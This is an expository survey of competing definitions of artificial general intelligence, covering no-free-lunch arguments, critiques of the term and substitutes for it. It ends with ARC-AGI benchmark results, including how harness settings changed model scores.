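Bennett keeps implementation-independence in the usual sense. He describes artificial minds "in a purely behaviourist manner", by their inputs and outputs, so a system of any material or architecture could qualify as his artificial scientist. But he applies the verdict to a working system in its surroundings rather than to a program. Burnell and colleagues similarly test a model together with its built-in tools.

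Moving the boundary means that a company could not show that a model was an AGI in one robot, harness or office and assume the verdict held in another. It would have to show that the model worked across those settings or limit its claim to the systems it had tested. Bennett also counts the energy a system needs to adapt, so two systems with identical behaviour could differ in adaptability because one has less efficient chips. Like Shieber's storage limit, this is a condition on resources that doesn't require any particular design.

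The comparison with a scientist leaves other choices open. If one system completes tasks 1 to 99 and another completes only task 100, neither is more adaptable by Bennett's rule. On a strict reading, an AGI would have to complete every task a human scientist completes, including those that require a human body. On a looser reading, somebody has to decide which tasks it may fail.

Bennett's theory also gives every task in a vocabulary the same probability, because he thinks any other choice would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But the vocabulary determines what counts as a separate task, so probabilities that are equal in one vocabulary may be unequal in another. In theory one could use a vocabulary that omits nothing, but Bennett acknowledges that people can build only systems with finite vocabularies.

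### No free lunch

Equal weights can make learning impossible, even though they seem fair. Suppose there are three lamps in a row, each either on (1) or off (0). A learner sees the first two and has to predict the third. Learner A predicts that it will match the second, and learner B predicts that it will differ from the second.

| The three lamps | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | right | wrong |
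| 0 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 1 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 1 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 0 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 1 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and so is every other possible rule, because whatever the first two lamps show, the third is on in one case and off in the other. If one switch controls all three lamps, only 000 and 111 can occur, and A is always right. If the lamps always alternate, B is always right.

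David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) explains, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all problems with two possible labels. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for methods that search for the best solution.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a learner can't get around the counting argument by learning from experience which problems are likely. Predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same argument applies to it.

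Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Inputs and responses are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each creature has a fixed response to each input, and it survives a day only if it repeats the number it receives. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors respond correctly to those numbers. If the original population contained every possible set of responses in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 responds correctly to a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than guessing. Selection has removed the creatures that failed without making the others any better at handling new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real evolution could do better because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones, so the starting population was never evenly mixed.

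A system that generalises must therefore begin with a bias it did not learn from data, which is how the theorems bear on implementation. The bias may come from an engineer's choice of architecture or from the way molecules tend to combine. A definition of AGI doesn't have to name the bias, but the question of which problems the bias should suit still arises, because "general" always means general over some distribution of problems, whether or not the definition states it.

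The theorems do not show that AGI is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* points out that it doesn't matter if a learner fails at problems nobody wants to solve. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers the objection by restricting intelligence to problems that occur in worlds with regularities. Both replies are convincing, but "worlds with regularities" is still very broad. Worlds where lamps match and worlds where they alternate are equally regular, yet they favour different learners.

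Ebtekar and colleagues propose a more specific bias. They favour short programs, as Legg and Hutter do, but measure length relative to the information already available from a "vantage point". A full description of *Hamlet* is as long as the play itself, apart from any compression, for someone who has never encountered it, but three words are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform their ideal one only to the extent that it already contains information about the data.

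The vantage point makes the choice of reference machine less arbitrary because it describes the learner's actual situation, but it also depends on implementation. For an AI program on a computer, Ebtekar and colleagues include in the vantage point the program's command-line interface, the connected storage and networks, and the program's own code. What counts as simple for the program therefore depends on its surroundings, much as Bennett would expect. Ebtekar and colleagues use the ideal predictor, which no computer can run, to explain why learning works, not to define AGI.

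### Are people general?

If no system is general over everything, human intelligence may not count as general either. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said that "human intelligence is actually quite specialized" and called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer". His team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence".

In December 2025 this turned into a public argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only have the illusion of being general. As evidence, he said that people play chess badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

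Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, but he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

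LeCun and Hassabis agree about the theorem but disagree about which limits to ignore. LeCun judges people by what they can do with the memory and time they have, while Hassabis judges the architecture by what it could do with as much of both as it needed. Without limits on time and memory, even a program that tries every possibility would count as general, but nothing could solve all computable problems within realistic limits, so requiring that would make the word useless. People normally use "general" in a relative sense, as when they call someone a general practitioner without expecting that doctor to treat everything.

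They disagreed about the word but reached similar conclusions about the technology of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

### Adaptability in place of generality

The following month, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis directly and set out an alternative in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, limited memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny share of possible problems. People don't notice this, they argue, because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse,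 and many animals do things that people cannot, such as navigating by echoes.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most definitions of AGI as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment. This criticism fails because Legg and Hutter set no pass mark and give simple environments more weight, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems assume equal weights. Goldfeder and colleagues call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats an educated adult as the model of generality. That objection depends on giving "general" an absolute meaning, which by their own argument no real system could satisfy.

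They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's approach, but they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark for progress.

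The definition seems to conflict with their case for specialisation. They argue that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because a specialist will do each job better, yet SAI must be able to adapt to both. Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces offers one way to reconcile the two, since the learner could be broad and each program narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists into larger systems. This raises the boundary question again, because their definition doesn't specify whether a collection of specialists counts as one SAI.

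The definition does not require a particular architecture either. Goldfeder and colleagues expect progress to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and from world models, which let it simulate the results of its possible actions. But they present these as promising methods, not as part of the definition of SAI.

Learning speed is harder to separate from implementation. If examiners measure it in hours, faster chips will raise the score. If they count training examples, they need to know what the system had learned before the test began, as with Chollet's measure. Goldfeder and colleagues say learning should happen under realistic resource limits, but they don't set any.

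They also leave open which tasks beyond human ability count as useful. They included the word "utility" to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, but acknowledge that they have not defined it precisely. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria and leave the choice to others.

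## The case for giving up a single definition of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI, but they replace it with another one-sentence definition. Other critics think looking for such a sentence is a mistake. They argue that people use "AGI" for several incompatible goals and that no technical result can give grounds for choosing between them.

### A meaning that keeps moving

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. He meant a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) describes how researchers later narrowed AGI to "cognitive tasks" because they found it much easier to build a program that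 wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to do only "most" economically valuable work, which Mitchell reads as a way of leaving out physical jobs that robots will not manage for some time.

Restricting AGI to cognitive tasks removes greasing a car and having a fight from Minsky's list. Restricting it instead to economically valuable work restores greasing a car, because garages pay people to do it, but largely removes reading Shakespeare.

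The standard has risen even as the range of tasks has narrowed. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view. He argues that whenever machines do a task thought to require "real intelligence," people change what the term means and dismiss the task as merely mechanical.

Mitchell also doubts that "cognitive" marks a clear boundary. Cognitive scientists have no rigorous definition of general intelligence, and most see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to a particular way of life. Many doubt that anyone can separate thinking from the body, emotions and social life it depends on. Mitchell does not conclude that the term is meaningless, but she expects long scientific work, rather than lawsuits or media debates, to settle what it means.

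### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating AGI as a "north-star goal", a single distant aim for the whole field. They describe six traps that AI researchers can fall into, and argue that the term "AGI" makes each one worse, though all six exist without it.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" begins with the "illusion of consensus". Because "AGI" is a familiar term, people who use it assume that they share a goal. One may want a machine that learns like a child, and another a machine that replaces office workers. As long as they use the same word, they have no reason to discuss which goal is better.

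An unspecified goal also leads to bad science. If researchers haven't decided what would count against a claim, almost any result can support it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a study that treated a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The word suggested a human faculty that nobody had shown the model to have. They add that machine-learning researchers often explore their data, then present the results as if they had been testing a hypothesis. A vague hypothesis makes this practice harder to detect.

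The next trap is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. People use "intelligence", like "health", for something they think is good to have, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. On a natural reading of OpenAI's definition, looking after an elderly man counts if a nursing home pays for it but not if his daughter does it for free. No experiment on machines could show whether that distinction is the right one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, traces much of the disagreement about AGI to such choices and proposes more democratic ways of making them.

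Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same charge against Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, even though it contains no list of human abilities. The charge is partly right there too, because giving simple environments more weight was a choice. But choosing a measure with a value judgement does not make its measurements subjective. A 100-metre sprint would be an absurd test of intelligence, but each runner's time would still not depend on anyone's opinion.

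If definitions contain values, it matters who chooses them. In a "goal lottery", the choice depends on money, fashion or luck. For decades researchers neglected deep learning for reasons that proved bad, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Benchmarks can have a similar effect, since a top score brings prestige and funding even if the system is no more useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical even of Chollet's puzzles, because the publicity around them encourages developers to chase the score.

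"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, a programmer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who describes a system as general can put off deciding what it is for. This also makes safety testing harder, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for every environment has no standard conditions.

Finally, few people set the goals. A system meant to do everything for everyone would affect many communities and compete with experts in many fields, but hardly any of those communities or experts help shape it. Most universities are also excluded because they can't afford to train large models.

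Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different lines of research.

They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. They acknowledge that Morris and colleagues' levels partly do this, and they do not rule out that other definitions could do more. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also argue that the word has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition will not stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto it.

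The point about cultural significance is the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on any fault in a particular definition. But it would apply equally to a successor term such as "superintelligence". If the field must have an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this goal does not meet the demand for specificity. Their argument also concerns goals for research, so someone can accept it and still want a definition of AGI for a narrower purpose, such as a test.

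### Who gains from a vague word

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go further, arguing that the vagueness is useful to the people who use the term. They say definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They point out that Mark Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI even though his company, Meta, was pursuing it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

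Hanna and Bender argue that the term "AGI" lets executives promise almost anything. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that AGI would solve climate change, so people need not worry about emissions from AI systems. Hanna and Bender also link promises of AGI to Stargate, a huge data-centre investment announced at the White House in January 2025, and to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed that year. In Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, a speaker who co-wrote the north-star paper similarly says that calling a technology "intelligent" and "general" makes whatever powerful people already want to build look good.

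Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the charge to the older term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues used in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender argues that they needed a label that would cover a mixed set of problems and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. She says that people still use the label to make separate, purpose-built systems for protein folding, chess and translation look like a single flexible machine. Her description fits protein models and chess engines, but it fits current language models poorly, because the same model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

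A precise definition can still serve the interests of the people who wrote it. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and they call this measure much better defined than the others. It is also the one most obviously designed around the two companies' interests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends examining who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it, as well as its technical content. A company's interest in the outcome doesn't make its definition a bad one, but it is a reason not to let the company apply the definition alone.

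### Why AGI may not be a milestone

When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, found this defensible but unimportant. They argue that if AGI were as momentous as its builders say, people should not need a definition to notice it. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because an explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked and its use had immediate consequences. They expect neither an unmistakable demonstration nor immediate consequences from AGI, since companies and institutions took decades to make full use of electricity and computers.

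They divide definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- Some definitions refer to effects on the world, as OpenAI's does when it mentions economically valuable work. But these effects are not properties of the AI system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could settle the matter.
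- Others refer to what goes on inside, such as whether the system understands cause and effect as people do. Researchers have trouble observing this, and systems have repeatedly passed outward tests, such as the Turing test, without having the hoped-for human qualities.
- Most refer to behaviour in controlled settings, usually scores on benchmarks. Developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful.

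People care about AGI because of its effects, but anyone applying a definition on the day a system is released has to examine the system. Its effects depend partly on decisions that other people have not yet made. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

This is a good argument against any definition meant to predict social change. It is weaker against Chollet's definition, which compares how efficiently systems learn, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues', which compares how evenly they perform, because neither depends on economic effects. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses or policymakers. That claim is too strong where a contract or law already attaches consequences to the term.

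They allow for one possible discontinuity, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes explosive. They want early warning of this but note that definitions of AGI do not provide it. A system could meet many of these definitions without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them.

The 2025 essay treated even a long-term economic transformation as uncertain, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. In medicine, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They criticise both people who ignore this bottleneck and people who point it out and stop there, and they want to find out whether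 drug testing can become faster.

Their new research organisation, STABL, will apply the same approach to AI research. It plans to give AI systems long, open-ended research tasks, because most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check. In a first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. Nobody needs a definition of AGI to run such a test or understand the result.

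### Contested or confused

People may argue endlessly about a word because they are confused, or because they disagree about something real. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) thought that disputes about art, democracy and the Christian tradition involved real disagreement. He thought no argument could settle the proper use of these concepts, though each side could have good arguments and evidence.

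He explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The players only bowl, but one team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no points or judges to settle which team that is. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions and try to win others over. Supporters can agree on everything that happened in a match and still disagree about who played best, because they value different aspects of bowling.

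Gallie set several conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets most of them at least partly.

| Gallie's condition | How AGI fares |
|---|---|
| The term credits something with a valued achievement | Usually met, since "intelligent" is a form of praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Met: reasoning, memory, learning and so on |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Met: some lists include mathematics and others do not |
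| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Met: chess lost its importance once programs had mastered it |
| Each side knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use | Met among researchers, less so among the public |
| All sides derive their use from a shared exemplar | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides helps to preserve or develop what the exemplar achieved | Impossible to judge without an exemplar |

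*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds several of Gallie's properties in AGI but leaves the shared exemplar undecided. Gallie introduced the exemplar to answer the objection that a team playing at fast bowling and a team playing at straight bowling are playing different games and only imagine they are rivals. He replied that they are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating the same original team or tradition. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, describes the exemplar as a common ancestor that each side claims to represent truly. Without one, a term may just be vague.

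The human mind is the most obvious exemplar for AGI, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, and Legg and Hutter gave people no special place on their scale. Another candidate is the early researchers' aim of building a machine with general intelligence, which the people who adopted "AGI" wanted to revive. Gallie allows a tradition to serve as the exemplar, but he was thinking of an achievement that later teams try to reproduce, and the early researchers left only an ambition.

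Gallie's account therefore fits some disputes about AGI but not others. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. resemble his rival teams, because both start from the human mind but weigh its abilities differently. OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work, has much less in common with Chollet's definition, which concerns efficient learning. That dispute is closer to the one Carnap found over "probability", a word people used for two concepts. Researchers can measure both how much paid work machines do and how efficiently they learn, and the two results conflict only if both are used to decide whether a machine is AGI.

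### What could replace AGI

Several writers have proposed separate names for the different things people want to know. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition refers only to effects on society, so it doesn't require a general system. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus raises this as an objection to defining AGI by a share of human work, since a different specialised system could replace each job, which would be impressive but not general. This isn't a problem for Karnofsky's purpose, because his term is meant to cover any AI that transforms society, including a collection of narrow programs.

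Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that people can recognise it only afterwards applies to transformative AI. Transformative AI also needs a measure of transformation. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, reports that some specialists expect huge changes that might not be clear in economic statistics. She suggests other signs, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

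Forecasters have used other terms. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The post argues that this would come after the developments that deserve attention. It also considers a "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose most of their ability to do so. That is closer to what worries them, but the loss might be gradual and have no specific date.

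Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI", which he describes with a list. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the list mixes capabilities of the system with actions that also require somebody to grant it access. Proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels belong to the first group, while ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people belong to the second. The same model could therefore meet the description in one company and fail it in another that had not given it an internet connection.

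Toner recommends that speakers name the milestone they think will change everything and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

| Substitute | Short? | Precise? | Independent of implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Yes | Only in retrospect, and only with an agreed measure | Yes, but it depends on how society uses the system |
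| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Fairly, though "every task" needs a list | Mostly, but cost depends on hardware |
| Powerful AI | No | In parts | Of architecture, but not of tools and permissions |
| Fully automated AI research | Yes | Fairly, once someone defines the research | Yes |
| AI as adaptable as people | Yes | No | Of architecture, but not of training history |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Fairly | Yes, if the "system" includes its power stations and factories |
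| Conscious AI | Yes | No, because scientists have no agreed test | Disputed |

The more precise substitutes for "AGI" are precise because they leave out generality. Automated AI research is easier to recognise than AGI because it is a single kind of work, but a system could do it without being able to plan a holiday. "AI as adaptable as people" keeps generality, but anyone using it must again choose which people, which tasks and how much preparation to consider. Someone interested in automation or dangerous capabilities may be glad to drop the term AGI, but a researcher who wants to know whether machines can handle new situations still has to define generality, whatever they call it.

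### In defence of a vague word

Xu replied to Mitchell soon after her essay appeared, in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”* (Xu, 2024). He accepts that AGI has no clear, rigorous definition but denies that this makes its meaning wholly unclear. In his view, "general" at least means that a system's purpose isn't tied to one domain. He thinks most AGI researchers would also agree that AGI is different from superintelligence. He sees no conflict between generality and Mitchell's point about bodies, since a system can depend on particular experience and still have a general way of learning from it.

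Others think the term is clear enough to apply now. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that general intelligence already exists in machines "by reasonable standards". They think much of the disagreement comes from confusion and from comparing machines unfairly with people. But people can still disagree about which standards are reasonable, since LeCun and Chollet also consider their own reasonable.

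A more modest defence is that a vague goal can still give people a direction. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The destination is clear enough to steer by from far away and becomes unclear only as the driver gets close. The region has no exact edge, but someone setting out from Chicago can head towards it without choosing between Oakland and San Jose.

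Toner uses a similar picture to argue for abandoning the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks the term worked well while every existing system was narrow, because anything in the cloud lay in roughly the same direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so listeners can no longer tell from the word what a speaker has in mind. Toner thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most respects. In the first post of her newsletter, she preferred "human-level AI" because it at least sounds vague, which prompts people to ask what the speaker means.

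The two comparisons are compatible, since a word can be a good guide for years and then stop being one. Whether it stops gradually or abruptly depends on how evenly abilities develop. If machines had progressed from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between definitions would hardly have mattered. Because machines' abilities are so uneven, Toner expects long gaps between when they meet different definitions. The comparison with a journey also assumes everyone wanted to go in that direction, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues dispute.

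Scientists often do useful research with central terms that they cannot define exactly. Biologists have studied species for centuries without agreeing on what a species is. The familiar definition, based on which organisms can breed with each other, does not work for bacteria that reproduce by dividing. Mitchell suggests that a science of AI may come to resemble astrobiology, which makes predictions about life on other planets without a perfect definition of life, and although nobody has ever seen life there.

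A biologist who reports that a pond contains 400 species of bacteria has to explain how she separated one species from another, because a different method could give a different number. She doesn't need to persuade other biologists that her definition of a species is the only correct one. Similarly, a company that announces AGI has to say which definition it used, but it doesn't have to settle what AGI really is.

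## Testing the learning definition: the ARC-AGI results

Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning and built a test, ARC-AGI, to go with the definition. The results show how much an examiner has to determine about a system before measuring how well it handles new problems. The test has had three versions. AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than two years on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

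### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, such as colouring in every closed shape, and shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. The puzzles don't require language or facts about the world, only basic ideas that children usually have by the age of four. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

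The winner of the first open competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did not help much, and GPT-4.5 scored only 10.3%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize (2025).

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but left out puzzles that could be solved by trial and error and added puzzles whose rules interact or depend on context. ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4%. In tests with more than 400 people, each puzzle was solved by at least two people, though the average participant solved 60%.

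The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles.

Very different kinds of systems have solved some of these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe a neural network with 7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with only 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle untrained and learns from that puzzle alone. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

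An examiner can mark all of these systems, and people, by looking only at the finished grid. The test can therefore measure ability on new puzzles without specifying a system's material or architecture. Training history is harder to ignore, because ARC Prize suspects that companies' models had practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test, presents each version as a response to weaknesses exposed by progress on the previous one. The response in ARC-AGI-3 was to abandon the puzzle format.

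### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 of the games are public.

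ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants tried each game once, without practice, and a game qualified if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished it. Some games were much harder than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

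The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, an AI system that completes the level then gets:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level. At five times the baseline it would score 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run there to save money. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. Later levels count for more, and the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

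Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. A model takes 20 actions each on levels 1 and 2, 40 each on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions time, computing power, data and risk as resources that an efficient learner would save, and calls reducing them all to a count of actions an "opinionated decision". In terms of Chollet's formula, the count covers experience within the game but not what the system knew beforehand. The designers tried to make prior knowledge less useful by avoiding letters, numbers, recognisable objects and similarities to existing games.

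ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline. It switched to the median player in April 2026 because one lucky choice early in a level could decide who came second. The median excludes everyone who gave up on the level, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player, who is better than the typical player among everyone who tried the level.

### What the model remembers between moves

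The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. ARC Prize attributed the low scores to three recurring errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Two months later OpenAI found that the harness had caused much of the trouble for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official software that made learning difficult:

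- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
- When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 pictures. In a long game, the model could no longer see the early moves in which it had found out what the keys do.

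OpenAI then tested the model with settings it uses in its own products. These settings keep the model's private reasoning and replace the record with a summary when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the same model was about 35 points behind in one harness and about 10 points behind in the other.

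When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

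| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the small differences between effort levels may be chance. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $18,800 for the best run compared with $26,100 for the standard harness.

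In the standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the mechanism OpenAI found may explain it. A model that does no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

The bottom row also suggests that keeping private reasoning explains only part of the improvement. If the model did little or no private reasoning, it had little to keep, so most of the 61-point gain must have come from a better record of the game. The published scores don't separate the two effects because the adapter changes both at once.

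Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The two models are 20.5 points apart in the standard harness and 2.5 points apart with adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, with 81.2%.

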